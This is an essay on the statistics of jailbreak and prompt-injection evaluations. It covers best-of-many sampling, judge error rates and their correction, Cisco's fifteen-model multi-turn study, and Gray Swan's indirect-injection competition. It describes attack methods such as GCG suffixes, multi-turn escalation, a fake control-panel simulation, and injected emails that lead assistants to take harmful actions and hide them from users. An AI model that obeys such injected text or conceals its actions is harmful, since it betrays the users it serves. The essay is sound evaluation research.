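In 2023, Huang and colleagues compared two ways of jailbreaking Llama 2 13B Chat. Their method, Generation Exploitation, leaves the harmful request unchanged and varies the settings that control how the model picks its words. The established method, GCG, adds a string of characters to the request and refines that string over 500 steps. They reported success rates of 89% for Generation Exploitation and 31% for GCG, and concluded that their method was more effective. If each rate came from 100 requests, the 95% confidence interval for the gap would run from about 47 to 69 points, so chance could not plausibly explain it.

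Generation Exploitation sampled 392 replies per request, eight under each of 49 settings, and a scoring model picked the most promising one for the judge. GCG got one reply to its finished prompt. The 89% is therefore a rough estimate of how often at least one of 392 replies succeeds, while the 31% estimates how often a single reply does. A request that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 independent tries.

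Chouldechova and colleagues reran the experiment with 49 replies per request at every setting. The success rate for a single reply stayed near 20%, except at the highest temperatures, but the chance of at least one success in 49 grew with temperature. Many requests became less likely to succeed on any one reply, while others went from practically no chance to a small one. A 2% chance per reply gives a 63% chance of at least one success in 49.

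Most of the apparent advantage therefore came from taking the best of many replies. With one reply each, GCG might have done better, since its 31% success rate is higher than the 20% in the rerun, although the two figures come from separate experiments. The team suggests a fairer test, in which GCG would also be counted as successful if any one of 392 prompts, drawn from its 500 intermediate ones, worked.

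### Unaltered prompts sampled 50 times

The same problem affects baselines. In 2024, Chu and colleagues compared 17 jailbreak methods on eight models, giving each method about 50 tries per request but trying the baseline, the unaltered request, only once. On Llama 2 7B Chat, the baseline succeeded 31% of the time, the best jailbreak succeeded 88% of the time, and most of the others scored below 60%. Chouldechova's team sampled 50 replies from the same model to each of the same 160 unaltered requests at temperature 2.0, and at least one reply succeeded for 83% of the requests.

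The team warns that the 83% and 88% are not directly comparable because it used a different judge from Chu's team. The 83% may also be too high, because a temperature of 2.0 often makes a model produce unlikely words, and a judge may misclassify the resulting nonsense as compliance.

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* gives some idea of the possible error. Its researchers sent 50 unaltered requests to Llama 2 7B Chat 100 times each, at the more usual temperature of 0.8. A classifier from Huang's study, also the source of Chouldechova's judge, counted 80% of the requests as successes. A model judge with more specific criteria counted 50%, and a third automatic judge, which looked only for refusal phrases, counted 100%. An informal manual review found 42%. With one reply per request, all three automatic judges had counted none. Repetition greatly raised the success rate on all of these measures,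 but the size of the increase depended heavily on the judge.

Some of Chu's requests also weren't harmful. Ten requests about political activity were supposed to breach OpenAI's usage policy, but Chouldechova and colleagues found that complying would clearly violate it in one case, arguably in seven, and not at all in two. Repeating a harmless request 50 times raises the success rate without revealing any danger.

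### Which steps apply to prompt injection

The point about attempt budgets applies directly, since repeated attempts also raised the success rate in CAISI's test. The baseline needs adapting, because an assistant that reads no injection will rarely do what the attacker wants. The closest equivalent to an unaltered request is a plain injection, such as a bare instruction at the end of an email, repeated as often as the elaborate attack. A test without any injection is also a useful control. In *LongPIBench* (2026), one small model's email summaries met the attacker's goal 2% of the time with no injection, 36% with a plain one and 79% with one that imitated an authority. The imitation therefore accounts for 43 of the 79 percentage points.

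Testers also need to say how they combined attacks. Suppose a tester tries two injections on 20 scenarios. One works on eight, the other on seven, and at least one of them works on twelve. The success rate is 40% for the better injection alone, but 60% if a scenario counts when either injection works. Chouldechova and colleagues found that jailbreak papers use the name "Top-1" for both calculations. Two results on AgentDojo differ in the same way. CAISI's 81% was the rate for its strongest single attack, whereas Bhagwatkar's 30% was the share of scenarios in which any stage of the attack worked.

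Comparisons between kinds of harm have a similar weakness. If a model complies with more requests about crime than about adult content, the crime requests may have been easier to get past it. Likewise, a higher hijacking rate in AgentDojo's Banking environment than in its Slack environment could reflect easier attacker goals rather than a particular weakness in tasks involving money.

### How judge errors shift a rate

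Suppose the estimands do match. The judge can still distort the comparison, and the size of the distortion follows from two error rates. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failures that it counts as successes. If *a* is the true attack success rate, real successes contribute TPR × *a* to the measured rate, and failures contribute FPR × (1 − *a*):

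expected rate = TPR × *a* + FPR × (1 − *a*)

In the earlier example of two systems with a true rate of 50% and a judge that is right 80% of the time, the TPR is 0.76 and the FPR 0.16 for one system, compared with 0.90 and 0.30 for the other:

0.76 × 0.5 + 0.16 × 0.5 = 0.46

0.90 × 0.5 + 0.30 × 0.5 = 0.60

When half of the attempts succeed, a judge accuracy of 80% means only that the TPR is 0.6 higher than the FPR. The measured attack success rate could be as low as 30%, if the judge had no false positives and a TPR of 0.6, or as high as 70%, if it caught every success and had an FPR of 0.4. Reporting a judge's accuracy is therefore not enough, even if the tester measures it separately for each model.

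Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) show in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that a judge overstates the rate whenever the true rate is below FPR/(FPR + 1 − TPR). For the two systems, the thresholds are 40% and 75%. Well-defended assistants are usually far below these thresholds, so false positives are the main concern. If attacks succeed 1% of the time and the judge has a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of only 0.02, the measured rate will be 2.9% on average, and about two-thirds of the counted successes will be false.

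Judges' errors have differed between models in practice. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study that used a rule-based judge and a ChatGPT judge. Both often mistook one of Claude 2.1's safe behaviours for a harmful reply, which rarely happened with other models. The rule-based judge gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet a higher attack success rate than Claude Haiku (40% to 24%), but the ChatGPT judge gave Sonnet a lower one (36% to 64%).

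Errors can also differ between attacks. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* tested an attack that translates requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. The judge that looked for refusal phrases gave it a success rate of 96%, the highest of eight attacks, while the judge with more specific criteria gave it 2.7%, the lowest. Of 50 replies from one model that the researchers inspected, 31 only translated the request back into English.

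Allowing more attempts per request makes false positives a bigger problem. Suppose a model refuses every time, but the judge wrongly flags one refusal in 100. If the judge's mistakes are independent and each request gets 392 replies, it will flag at least one reply for 98% of the requests. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) suggests that such errors are common. In that study, people labeled 6,642 replies that an automatic judge had flagged as harmful, and by the paper's counts only 1,437 (22%) were harmful. The paper instead gives 22% as the share that were harmless, but it also reports fewer replies at each higher level of harmfulness, which fits the counts.

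The paper tested four other judges on such replies and found that, on average, they did only slightly better than chance. This probably understates their overall accuracy, because people labelled only replies that the first judge had flagged, which left out most of the obvious refusals. For the same reason, the sample can't show how many real successes the first judge missed.

### Correcting for known error rates

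If a tester knows the judge's error rates, solving the equation for *a* removes the bias:

*a* = (measured rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, from 1978. For the two systems, it gives (0.46 − 0.16)/0.60 and (0.60 − 0.30)/0.60, both of which equal 50%.

In practice, the tester has to estimate the error rates from replies that people have labelled. Lee and colleagues include that uncertainty in the variance of the corrected rate:

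(*q*(1 − *q*)/*n* + (1 − *a*)² × FPR(1 − FPR)/*n*₀ + *a*² × TPR(1 − TPR)/*n*₁) / (TPR − FPR)²

Here *q* is the measured rate over *n* attempts, and *n*₀ and *n*₁ are the numbers of labelled failures and successes. Suppose the judge counts 600 successes in 1,000 attempts, and the tester estimates a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.30 from 50 labelled successes and 50 labelled failures. The ordinary interval is 57% to 63%, which excludes the true rate of 50%. The corrected interval is about 36% to 64%. Even unlimited attempts would narrow it only to about 37% to 63%, because most of the uncertainty comes from the 100 labels.

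The correction becomes unstable when the TPR and FPR are close, because the formula divides by their difference. If they differ by 0.1, a two-point error in the measured rate becomes a 20-point error in the corrected rate. If the two rates are equal, the judge's verdicts carry no information about success.

Too few labels can also produce impossible rates. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), a non-security study, applied the correction to one dataset with only three labelled items of one kind, and three of the four corrected rates were negative. A test of a resistant assistant could easily have this problem, because the corrected rate is negative whenever the measured rate is below the estimated FPR.

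A judge that misses most successes makes the measured attack success rate too low. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined a judge that recognised only about a fifth of the kinds of failure in a commercial agent. Suppose a judge catches one successful injection in five, has no false positives and finds no successes in 100 attempts. The exact interval for the measured rate goes up to 3.6%, so the true rate could be as high as about 18%.

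Testers can save labelling work by using one model's error rates to correct another's score, but this is risky. In the example with two systems, the TPR is 0.6 higher than the FPR on both, so the judge appears equally good at scoring them. But applying the lower-scoring system's error rates to both would give 50% and 73%, widening the false gap from 14 points to 23. Fiedler (2026) found a worse failure in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, where judges marked two models' answers to biology questions. For one judge, the difference between TPR and FPR was 0.09 on one model's answers and 0.38 on the other's. Using a shared correction in that subject favoured the wrong model with high confidence.

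Fiedler also tested an alternative, PPI++, which starts with the success rate among the labelled replies and adjusts it according to how the judge's rate on the full test differs from its rate on those replies. PPI++ remained more stable with poor judges, but it generally requires labels for every model. Lee and colleagues show that methods of this kind can be biased if the labelled replies come from a different mix of cases than the test. A tester comparing two models should therefore label a random sample of each model's replies to the actual attacks.

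### Checking what the agent did

Prompt-injection tests can often check a record of the agent's actions instead of judging harmfulness. According to *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, four of five benchmarks rely mainly on fixed checks of that record. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) applied AgentDojo's checks to saved logs from 13 models, so anyone with the logs and the code could reproduce the scoring.

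The equation for judge error still applies when the judge is a program, but readers can usually find the cause of its mistakes in the code. *AgentArmor* (2025) describes an AgentDojo check for stolen emails that counts the attack as failed if a single email is missing or the agent misspells the attacker's address. Whether that is an error depends on the estimand, as with AgentDojo's other strict checks.

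Some goals produce free text, which a program can't easily score. *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026) handles this by having a program extract the relevant field, such as the emails sent to one recipient. Claude Sonnet 4 then answers a yes-or-no question about that field three times, and the majority answer is used. For Ana's assistant, the program could extract the summary and ask whether it contains a recipe, so a warning about banana bread would no longer count as a hijack. However, the benchmark counts a crashed check as false, so a bug in an attack check can make a model look safer than it is.

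*LivePI* (2026) instead uses GPT-5.3 as a judge, giving it the full record of each run and, where available, evidence from programs. The judge decides separately whether the agent followed the attacker's instructions and whether the attacker achieved the goal, so the benchmark can report a rate for each. But the judge also reads the injected text, which might mislead it. Debenedetti's team avoided model judges for this reason. The judge's error rate may also differ between agents, even though the same judge is used for all of them.

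### Counting only successes that recur

A model judge may also give different verdicts on the same reply. In *The Great Pretender*, Monteuuis, Chen and Petit of Qualcomm (2026) measured how much randomness affects jailbreak scores. They tested four attacks on five open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and judged the replies with two sizes of Llama Guard 3. They propose counting a jailbreak as successful only if the judge labels it harmful in all *k* evaluations.

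Raising *k* from one to ten lowered the success rates by 12 to 24 percentage points. For the attack PAIR, the rate fell from 96% to 80%. Raising the judge's temperature from zero to one had a larger effect, lowering the rates by 15 to 54 points. The largest drop, from 86% to 32%, was for the attack Crescendo when *k* was ten. Changing the attack's random seed shifted most results by up to 20 points and one set of results by 50.

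The precision of these figures is unclear because the paper mentions a set of ten prompts in one place and 1,000 in another, with five seeds per prompt. For an 80% success rate, 50 independent trials would give a 95% Wilson interval of 67% to 89%, and 5,000 would give 79% to 81%.

The rate was the same for one evaluation as for ten when the judge's temperature was zero. The drop at higher temperatures therefore came from the judge giving inconsistent verdicts, not from the jailbreak failing on later attempts. Requiring unanimity removes some false positives but also discards real successes. If a judge recognises a clear success 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it will do so ten times in a row only about 60% of the time.

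Setting the judge's temperature to zero takes fewer calls than asking it ten times, although a hosted model's answers may still vary. Monteuuis and colleagues sent harmless prompts to two Claude models at temperature zero and found exact-match rates of 98.5% for Haiku 4.5 and 58.5% for Sonnet 4.6. Neither approach makes a judge accurate, since a judge can make the same mistake all ten times.

Monteuuis and colleagues apply the same rule when they build an attack set, including a prompt only if it succeeds every time in several tries. They argue that a jailbreak that works reliably is more dangerous than one that worked once by luck. Reliable attacks are also easier for other researchers to reproduce, so the rule is a sensible way to build a static attack set.

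Counting an attack as successful only if every attempt succeeds is a poor measure of risk, however. If each attempt independently has a 30% chance of success, the chance that all ten attempts succeed is about six in a million, but the chance that at least one succeeds is 97%. An attacker who wants Ana's assistant to forward her messages needs only one success. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* therefore recommends reporting how the chance of at least one confirmed failure by the model grows with repeated attempts. Monteuuis and colleagues acknowledge that counting any success is appropriate for an attacker who is satisfied with one.

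Testers can use both ideas if they separate rechecking a judgment from repeating an attack. A second judge or a person can recheck each reply the first judge flagged, without requiring the attack to succeed again. If testers also publish the number of confirmed successes for each scenario, readers can count the scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded or those in which every attempt did.

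## Cisco's comparison of fifteen models

Cisco, the networking and security company, tested fifteen closed models with single-turn and multi-turn attacks. A single-turn attack is one prompt followed by one reply. In a multi-turn attack, the attacker sends several messages, adapting each new one to the model's last reply. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026) reports the results of 30,090 single-turn prompts (2,006 per model) and 6,986 multi-turn attacks across 1,456 conversations.

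The two tests ranked the models very differently. The sample is large enough to establish that, and to show that two of the fifteen models were much more vulnerable to multi-turn attacks than the rest, but it is too small to rank the eight most resistant models.

### What the attacks asked for

Cisco labels some of its single-turn prompts as direct prompt injection and others as jailbreaks. By Willison's test, most of the study's prompts are jailbreaks, because they were meant to elicit content such as hate speech, profanity and specialised advice. The multi-turn categories include murder and bomb threats. A few prompts, such as attempts to extract the model's instructions, are closer to direct injection. SC Media still reported the study as a test of "prompt injection attacks". The results are weak evidence about whether Ana's assistant would obey an instruction in the caterer's email.

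Cisco also has a commercial interest in the results. In its summary, Cisco concludes that protection has to move outside the model, then names Cisco AI Defense, which it sells for that purpose. High attack success rates help sell such a product, although it is less clear that Cisco gains from any particular ranking of the models. Conley and Chang acknowledge that the team chose many prompts because they had worked well before, so the rates do not estimate how often attacks succeed in real use.

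The study did not test harmless requests, so a model that refused everything would have come first. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces a safety index with Cisco among its partners. The index avoids this problem by also scoring whether models answer harmless requests on the same subjects.

### Single-turn and multi-turn results

These are the results for ten of the fifteen models. Cisco tested Grok 4.1 Fast twice, with reasoning on and off, and counted each setting as a separate model.

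| Model | Single-turn | Multi-turn | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% | +54.15 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% | +55.25 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98% | 43.47% | +19.49 |
| Nova Micro | 64.91% | 30.85% | −34.06 |
| Nova Lite | 63.61% | 28.87% | −34.74 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% | +21.94 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.74% | 23.50% | +18.76 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.6% | 16.20% | +12.6 |
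| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% | +8.97 |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% | −26.16 |

Nova Micro was 47 points more vulnerable than Gemini 3 Pro to single prompts but 43 points less vulnerable in conversations, a reversal too large for sampling error to explain.

The cause of the changes is harder to identify. Each new message gives the attacker another try, so part of an increase may come from repetition alone. If an attacker sent GPT-5.4 ten independent prompts, each with a 2.74% chance of success, at least one would succeed 24% of the time, almost exactly the multi-turn rate. Differences in difficulty would make the true figure lower, as in CAISI's repeated test. To measure how much the conversation itself adds, testers could send each single-turn prompt as many times as the attacker gets turns. *MT-JailBench* (2026) warns that one multi-turn method may beat another only because it has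 a larger search budget.

Repetition can't explain why the three Nova models resisted attacks better in conversations. A multi-turn attacker could open with the same prompt that works on its own, so extra turns should not halve the attack success rate. The two tests must have differed in some other way, perhaps in the attacker's goals or the judge's scoring. A fairer comparison would use the same goals in both tests. *MultiBreak* (2026) did this and still found higher success rates in conversations.

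An earlier Cisco study, *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (Chang, Conley and colleagues, 2025), gives more detail about the method. It tested eight open models, and all were more vulnerable in conversations. The paper describes the increase as twofold to tenfold, but its own figures range from 1.7-fold to 8.5-fold. GPT-3.5 Turbo, already an old model, wrote the attacks and judged the replies. Conversations averaged five to ten turns.

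Conley and Chang do not say whether the 2026 study used the same attacker and judge, and leave the scoring procedure outside the report's scope. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends that multi-turn studies state the maximum number of turns, whether each trial starts a new conversation, and whether success means one harmful reply or a completed task. Without these details, another team could not replicate Cisco's multi-turn rates, even with its own attacks.

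Cisco also publishes a leaderboard that combines the two results. Sambamoorthy, Chang and Conley explain that it weights the tests equally, which puts GPT-5.4 ahead of Nova 2 Lite by 86 to 79. Nova 2 Lite would be ahead if the multi-turn test counted for more than about 65% of the score. Shvartsman's *Cisco Built an LLM Security Leaderboard* reproduces the leaderboard's scores for GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They match the report's to the decimal, so they almost certainly come from the same runs and don't independently confirm the report.

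### How many trials are behind each multi-turn rate

If the 1,456 conversations were divided equally among the fifteen models, each model would have about 97, and its rate would have a sampling error of up to 10 points either way. Some of the rates fit samples this small. For example, 7.89% is 6 out of 76, and 88.30% is 83 out of 94.

But Conley and Chang calculated the rates from attacks, not conversations, with about 466 attacks per model. Gemini 3 Pro's rate of 73.35% confirms this, because no fraction with a denominator below 319 rounds to that figure, but 344/469 does. The other two rates match 37/469 and 415/470.

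The error would be at most 4.5 points if the 466 attacks were independent, but they probably were not, because they came in groups of about five. In the 2025 study, Chang and colleagues applied five strategies, such as role-play and gradual escalation, to each of 96 malicious goals. The 2026 study used the same five main strategies, and most of its content categories have five attacks per model. Each group therefore probably consists of five approaches to one goal, and a model that refuses one may well refuse the others.

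By the design-effect formula, a correlation of 0.3 within groups of 4.8 would reduce the effective sample size to about 218 and raise the error to as much as 6.6 points. If the attacks in each group always succeeded or failed together, the effective size would be 97. The error for each model is therefore likely between 4.5 and 10 points when the rate is near 50%, and smaller near zero or 100%.

### Which rankings the sample supports

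Fifteen models form 15 × 14 / 2 = 105 pairs. If all fifteen were equally vulnerable, testing every pair at the usual 5% level would produce about five false differences. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides 5% by the number of comparisons, so a pair counts as different only if its p-value is below about 0.0005. By that standard, about 70 of the 105 pairs differ if the 466 attacks are independent, but only about 36 differ if the effective sample size is 97.

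These comparisons also give each model a range of possible ranks, where rank 1 is the most resistant. With independent attacks, one model is clearly more resistant than Claude Opus 4.6 and five are clearly more vulnerable, so Opus 4.6 could rank anywhere from second to tenth. The table lists this range for all fifteen models.

| Model | Multi-turn rate | Possible ranks, 466 independent attacks | Possible ranks, effective sample of 97 |
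|---|---|---|---|
| Nova 2 Lite | 7.89% | 1–7 | 1–10 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 11.16% | 1–8 | 1–12 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 12.18% | 1–8 | 1–12 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 12.61% | 1–8 | 1–12 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 12.97% | 1–8 | 1–12 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13.36% | 1–8 | 1–12 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.53% | 1–8 | 1–12 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16.20% | 2–10 | 1–12 |
| GPT-5.2 | 23.50% | 8–12 | 1–13 |
| GPT-5.4 | 24.68% | 8–12 | 1–13 |
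| Nova Lite | 28.87% | 9–12 | 2–13 |
| Nova Micro | 30.85% | 9–12 | 2–13 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 43.47% | 13 | 9–13 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 73.35% | 14 | 14–15 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 88.30% | 15 | 14–15 |

The last column is probably too pessimistic. Cisco used the same prompt banks for every model, so a paired analysis could distinguish more of the models. Cisco could also resample whole groups of attacks many times, recalculate all fifteen rates each time and report how often each model came first, second and so on. That method is easy to explain, but it can give overly narrow ranges of ranks when models are nearly tied.

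The single-turn test has more trials, but some models' results are still close. GPT-5.4's 2.7% and Claude Opus 4.6's 3.6% are about 55 and 73 successful attacks out of 2,006. The gap of 0.9 points has a 95% interval from about −0.2 to 2.0 and a p-value of 0.11, so the test does not show that GPT-5.4 is more resistant. Reliably detecting a gap that small would take about 6,000 prompts per model. Here too, results for each prompt might show whether the models differ. If every prompt that worked on GPT-5.4 also worked on Opus 4.6, the 18 extra successes would be very strong evidence of a difference, but if the two models failed on entirely different prompts, the gap could easily be due to chance.

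Conley and Chang publish an error margin for each model and warn against reading much into small differences in rank, noting that the order could change if they ran the test again. The largest gaps seem more likely to last. In July 2026 the research group FAR.AI tested four newer models (*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). Its testers broke the safeguards of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each, but did not break those of Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. FAR.AI measured the cost of obtaining help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks, so its results support the broad pattern but do not replicate Cisco's rates.

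### The effect of reasoning

When Cisco switched reasoning on, Grok 4.1 Fast's multi-turn rate fell from 88% to 43%. The 95% interval for the drop is about 39 to 50 points if the attacks are independent, and about 33 to 57 points if the effective sample is 97. The single-turn rate also fell by 10 points, with an interval of about 7 to 13. Chance does not plausibly explain either drop.

The difference matters in practice because reasoning is off by default, according to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds*. Infosecurity Magazine's *All Major LLMs Exposed to Multi-Turn Manipulation, Warn Researchers* reported the effect backwards, saying reasoning made Grok more vulnerable.

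This is still one comparison on one model. Cisco treats the two versions as identical apart from reasoning, but outsiders can't check whether xAI, Grok's developer, also gives them different hidden instructions or filters. Testers have a strong reason to record the reasoning setting, but the result doesn't show that reasoning protects models in general. To show that, a tester would need to switch reasoning on and off in several models from different developers.

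### Cisco's release thresholds

Conley and Chang propose three rules for organisations that release or deploy models. One is to publish the success rate for each multi-turn strategy. This would be useful, but each model faced only about 93 attacks per strategy, so the error in each rate could reach 10 percentage points even if those attacks were independent.

Another rule would hold back a release if the success rate rose by more than 3 points on any of six kinds of prompt: the three manipulation methods and the three content types with the highest success rates. The team chose 3 points because the largest single-turn error in the study was 2.11 points. But a regression is the difference between two measurements. If they are independent, the error of that difference is √2 times the error of one measurement, or 2.98 points, which leaves almost no margin.

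A bigger problem is that the 2.11 points come from all 2,006 prompts, while the rule applies to much smaller groups. In the 2025 study, one attack technique had only 21 prompts. If each of the six groups had 100 prompts and a true success rate of 30%, a group's measured rate would rise by more than 3 points about a third of the time, even if the new version were no more vulnerable than the old one. If the six results were independent, at least one would trigger the rule in about 90% of releases. Reusing the same prompts would reduce these false alarms. With separate samples, reliably detecting a rise from 30% to 33% would take about 3,800 prompts per group for each release.

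The same threshold is too lenient for a resistant model with a large sample. If GPT-5.4's single-turn rate doubled from 2.7% to 5.5%, the increase would be more than four standard errors on 2,006 prompts but still below the 3-point threshold. A better rule would set the largest acceptable increase for each group and hold the release unless the confidence interval excluded anything larger.

The third rule would flag a model for manual review if its single-turn and multi-turn rates differed by more than 15 points. It flags eight of the fifteen models. Five of those models have gaps clearly above 15 points: the three Nova models, Gemini 3 Pro, and Grok with reasoning off. The intervals for GPT-5.2 and Grok with reasoning on include 15 even if the attacks are independent, and GPT-5.4's does too if the effective sample is 97. Claude Opus 4.6 is not flagged because its gap is 12.6 points, but its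 interval also extends past 15.

More trials would make the third rule more consistent, but it still wouldn't be a good measure of risk. It flags Nova 2 Lite, which had the lowest multi-turn rate, but would pass a model that failed 60% of the attempts in each test. If a developer cut a model's single-turn rate from 12% to 2% while its multi-turn rate stayed at 20%, the gap would grow from 8 points to 18, and only the safer version would be sent for review. Separate limits on the two rates would avoid this.

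## Gray Swan's public competition and the benchmark built from it

Cisco chose the attacks for its comparison, whereas Gray Swan, a security company founded by researchers from Carnegie Mellon University, collected attacks through a public competition with $40,000 in prizes. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios, of which 8,648 succeeded. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

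That is nine times as many attempts as in Cisco's single-turn test. But the participants chose what to attack and learned as they went, so the rates are much less certain than one would expect from so many attempts. Gray Swan also turns successful attacks into a fixed benchmark, which Anthropic cited when it released Claude Opus 5 in July 2026. The benchmark tests every model with the same attacks, but it covers few scenarios, and the attacks succeeded against older models.

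### What counted as a success

Each scenario gave the model a partly finished conversation in which the attacker controlled one piece of outside text, such as an email, a code comment or an advertisement on a web page. In one, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails, and the attacker writes the body of a marketing email. The attacker's goal is to make the assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and omit it from the summary. So all the attacks were indirect injections, unlike most of Cisco's.

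An attempt usually succeeded only if the agent took the harmful action and hid it from the user. A program checked the action, and a model judge scored the agent's final reply from 0 to 10 on up to three criteria, with a pass mark of 7. The team based the pass mark on earlier competitions and did not tune it on this data. Of the 41 scenarios, 32 used both checks, seven used only the program and two used only the model judge.

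The concealment requirement exaggerates the gap between the best and worst models. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and satisfied the model judge in about 53% of those cases, which gives its published rate of 8.5%. Opus 4.5 satisfied the judge in only about 24% of such cases, so its published rate of 0.5% corresponds to taking the action in about 2% of attempts. Gemini therefore took the action about eight times as often as Opus 4.5, although its published rate is 17 times as high. If Ana's assistant forwarded her messages to an attacker and mentioned this in its summary, the attempt would count as a failed attack even though the attacker had the messages.

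The success rate also depends on the denominator. Participants saw the agent's reply before deciding whether to submit an attack for judging, and they submitted about a quarter of their attempts. The team divided successes by all attempts, which gives 3.2% across all models. Dividing by submissions would give 12.8%.

### Why the attempts are not a random sample

Participants could switch freely between models and scenarios, which can make equally vulnerable models look different. Suppose attacks on either of two models work 10% of the time in an easy scenario and 1% of the time in a hard one. If participants make 80% of their attempts on the first model in the easy scenario, but only 20% of their attempts on the second, and the rest in the hard one, the overall success rates will be 8.2% and 2.8%. The team calculated success rates by dividing total successes by total attempts, which leaves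 this distortion in place. Averaging the success rates from each scenario would remove it.

The models did not all face the same scenarios either. The reported rates exclude four scenarios from a pilot round, leaving 37. Three models couldn't read images, so the team didn't test them on the eight scenarios in which an agent operates a screen. Attacks on Gemini succeeded most often in those scenarios, at a rate of 16.2%, compared with 8.9% when it used ordinary tools. Dziemian and colleagues note that Gemini would still have ranked last without them, but by a smaller margin.

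Later attempts also depended on earlier ones, because participants could reuse whatever worked. The most successful template presented the conversation as a simulation with a fake control panel. One participant used it in 63 nearly identical successful attacks across 21 scenarios and nine models. GPT-5.1 was added only in the second main round, after attackers had had time to practise.

The 50 most active participants made about 88% of the attempts, or roughly 4,800 each. Even a correlation of 0.01 between the outcomes of attempts by the same person would reduce the effective sample size of those 239,000 attempts to about 4,900. Participants' success rates would only need a standard deviation of about 1.8 percentage points to produce that correlation, and differences in skill probably made them vary more than that.

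The published intervals do not reflect any of this. For scenarios with ordinary tools, the paper reports a success rate of 4.82%, with a 95% interval of 4.68% to 4.96%. An interval that narrow would require about 90,000 independent attempts. The interval shows how precisely the team measured these participants' success rate, but another group of participants could easily produce a rate outside it.

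More attempts per scenario cannot make up for having only 37 scenarios. Participants broke Opus 4.5 in 13 of them, after an average of about 320 attempts per scenario. If the 37 were a random sample of possible scenarios, the 95% Wilson interval for the share that attackers could break with similar effort would be 22% to 51%.

### What the team did about it

The competition hid the models' names and gave each participant a different set of aliases. The first alias on the list was the default, so the default model was effectively random. The aliases would have stopped participants from picking a model for its reputation, but not from concentrating on whichever one they found easiest to attack.

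The team also removed exact duplicates of an attack on the same model and scenario by comparing hashes of the text. A hash changes if a single character changes, so all 63 versions of the simulation attack stayed in.

Dziemian and colleagues argue that the ranking reflects differences between the models rather than uneven effort by the attackers. Most models had between 130 and 160 attackers each, and those with more attackers did not clearly have higher attack success rates. But groups of similar size could still differ greatly in skill and time spent, especially when 50 people did most of the attacking.

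They also found that successes against each model accumulated at a roughly constant rate, and that the models' order was mostly stable. This makes it less likely that the order depends on when the competition stopped. However, a constant rate doesn't show that attempts were independent, because participants could have been improving while the easy attacks ran out. Successes against Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3.1 rose sharply when participants discovered attacks that worked broadly.

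The gap between Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro is large enough that these problems probably don't explain it, but the smaller gaps are less certain. The paper suggests that robustness may improve with capability within a model family, citing attack success rates of 1.3% for Claude Haiku 4.5, 1.0% for Sonnet 4.5 and 0.5% for Opus 4.5. But the team ran Haiku with reasoning on and the other two with it off, so comparing Haiku with them changes both the model and the setting.

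The team warns against treating the rates as measures of security in real deployments. It calls them an upper bound because the attackers could see the whole conversation and knew which action to aim for. That knowledge may have raised the rates, but an average over good and bad attempts understates what a skilled attacker can do. When the team reran successful attacks on the Claude and GPT models they had originally broken, at least half worked again. Someone who already has an attack that works on Opus 4.5 may therefore have a chance of success nearer 50% than 0.5%.

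CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* still supports running such contests, because people competing to find new attacks resemble real adversaries more closely than a static attack set does, particularly when the models already resist known attacks. The competition was useful for finding weaknesses, which it did in every model, but it was a poor way to estimate their frequency.

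### From successful attacks to a benchmark

The team built the first version of the benchmark by selecting up to nine successful attacks for each combination of model and scenario. It then ran the resulting 2,679 attacks on all 13 models and two others. Replaying attacks removes the problem of uneven effort, because every model that can read images is tested on the same list. It also allows paired comparisons.

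The success rates were much higher than in the competition, because every attack on the list had already worked on at least one model. They ranged from 2.5% for Opus 4.5 to 53% for Qwen3 VL 235B. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most vulnerable model in the competition, had a rate of 45%.

These rates depend on which models the attacks came from. Gemini 2.5 Pro contributed 344 attacks and Opus 4.5 only 44, because attackers had fewer successes against Opus. The attacks that had broken Opus worked 44% to 81% of the time on the other models, while those that had broken Qwen3 VL worked 0% of the time on Opus. A strong model can therefore easily resist most of the attacks, and its score depends on a small number of difficult ones. Opus 4.5's 2.5% success rate represents about 67 successful attacks, and at least 22 of them came from the 44 that participants had developed against Opus.

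Participants developed none of the listed attacks against models released later, so those models' scores will tend to look better than the scores of models that took part, though the size of this advantage varies. Attacks succeeded 16% of the time against Gemini 3 Pro, one of the two added models, compared with 45% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even if all 344 attacks found against Gemini 2.5 Pro worked on it again, the remaining attacks would still have succeeded about 37% of the time, so Gemini 3 Pro was more resistant to this list. This result doesn't measure how well it would resist people who spent two weeks attacking it.

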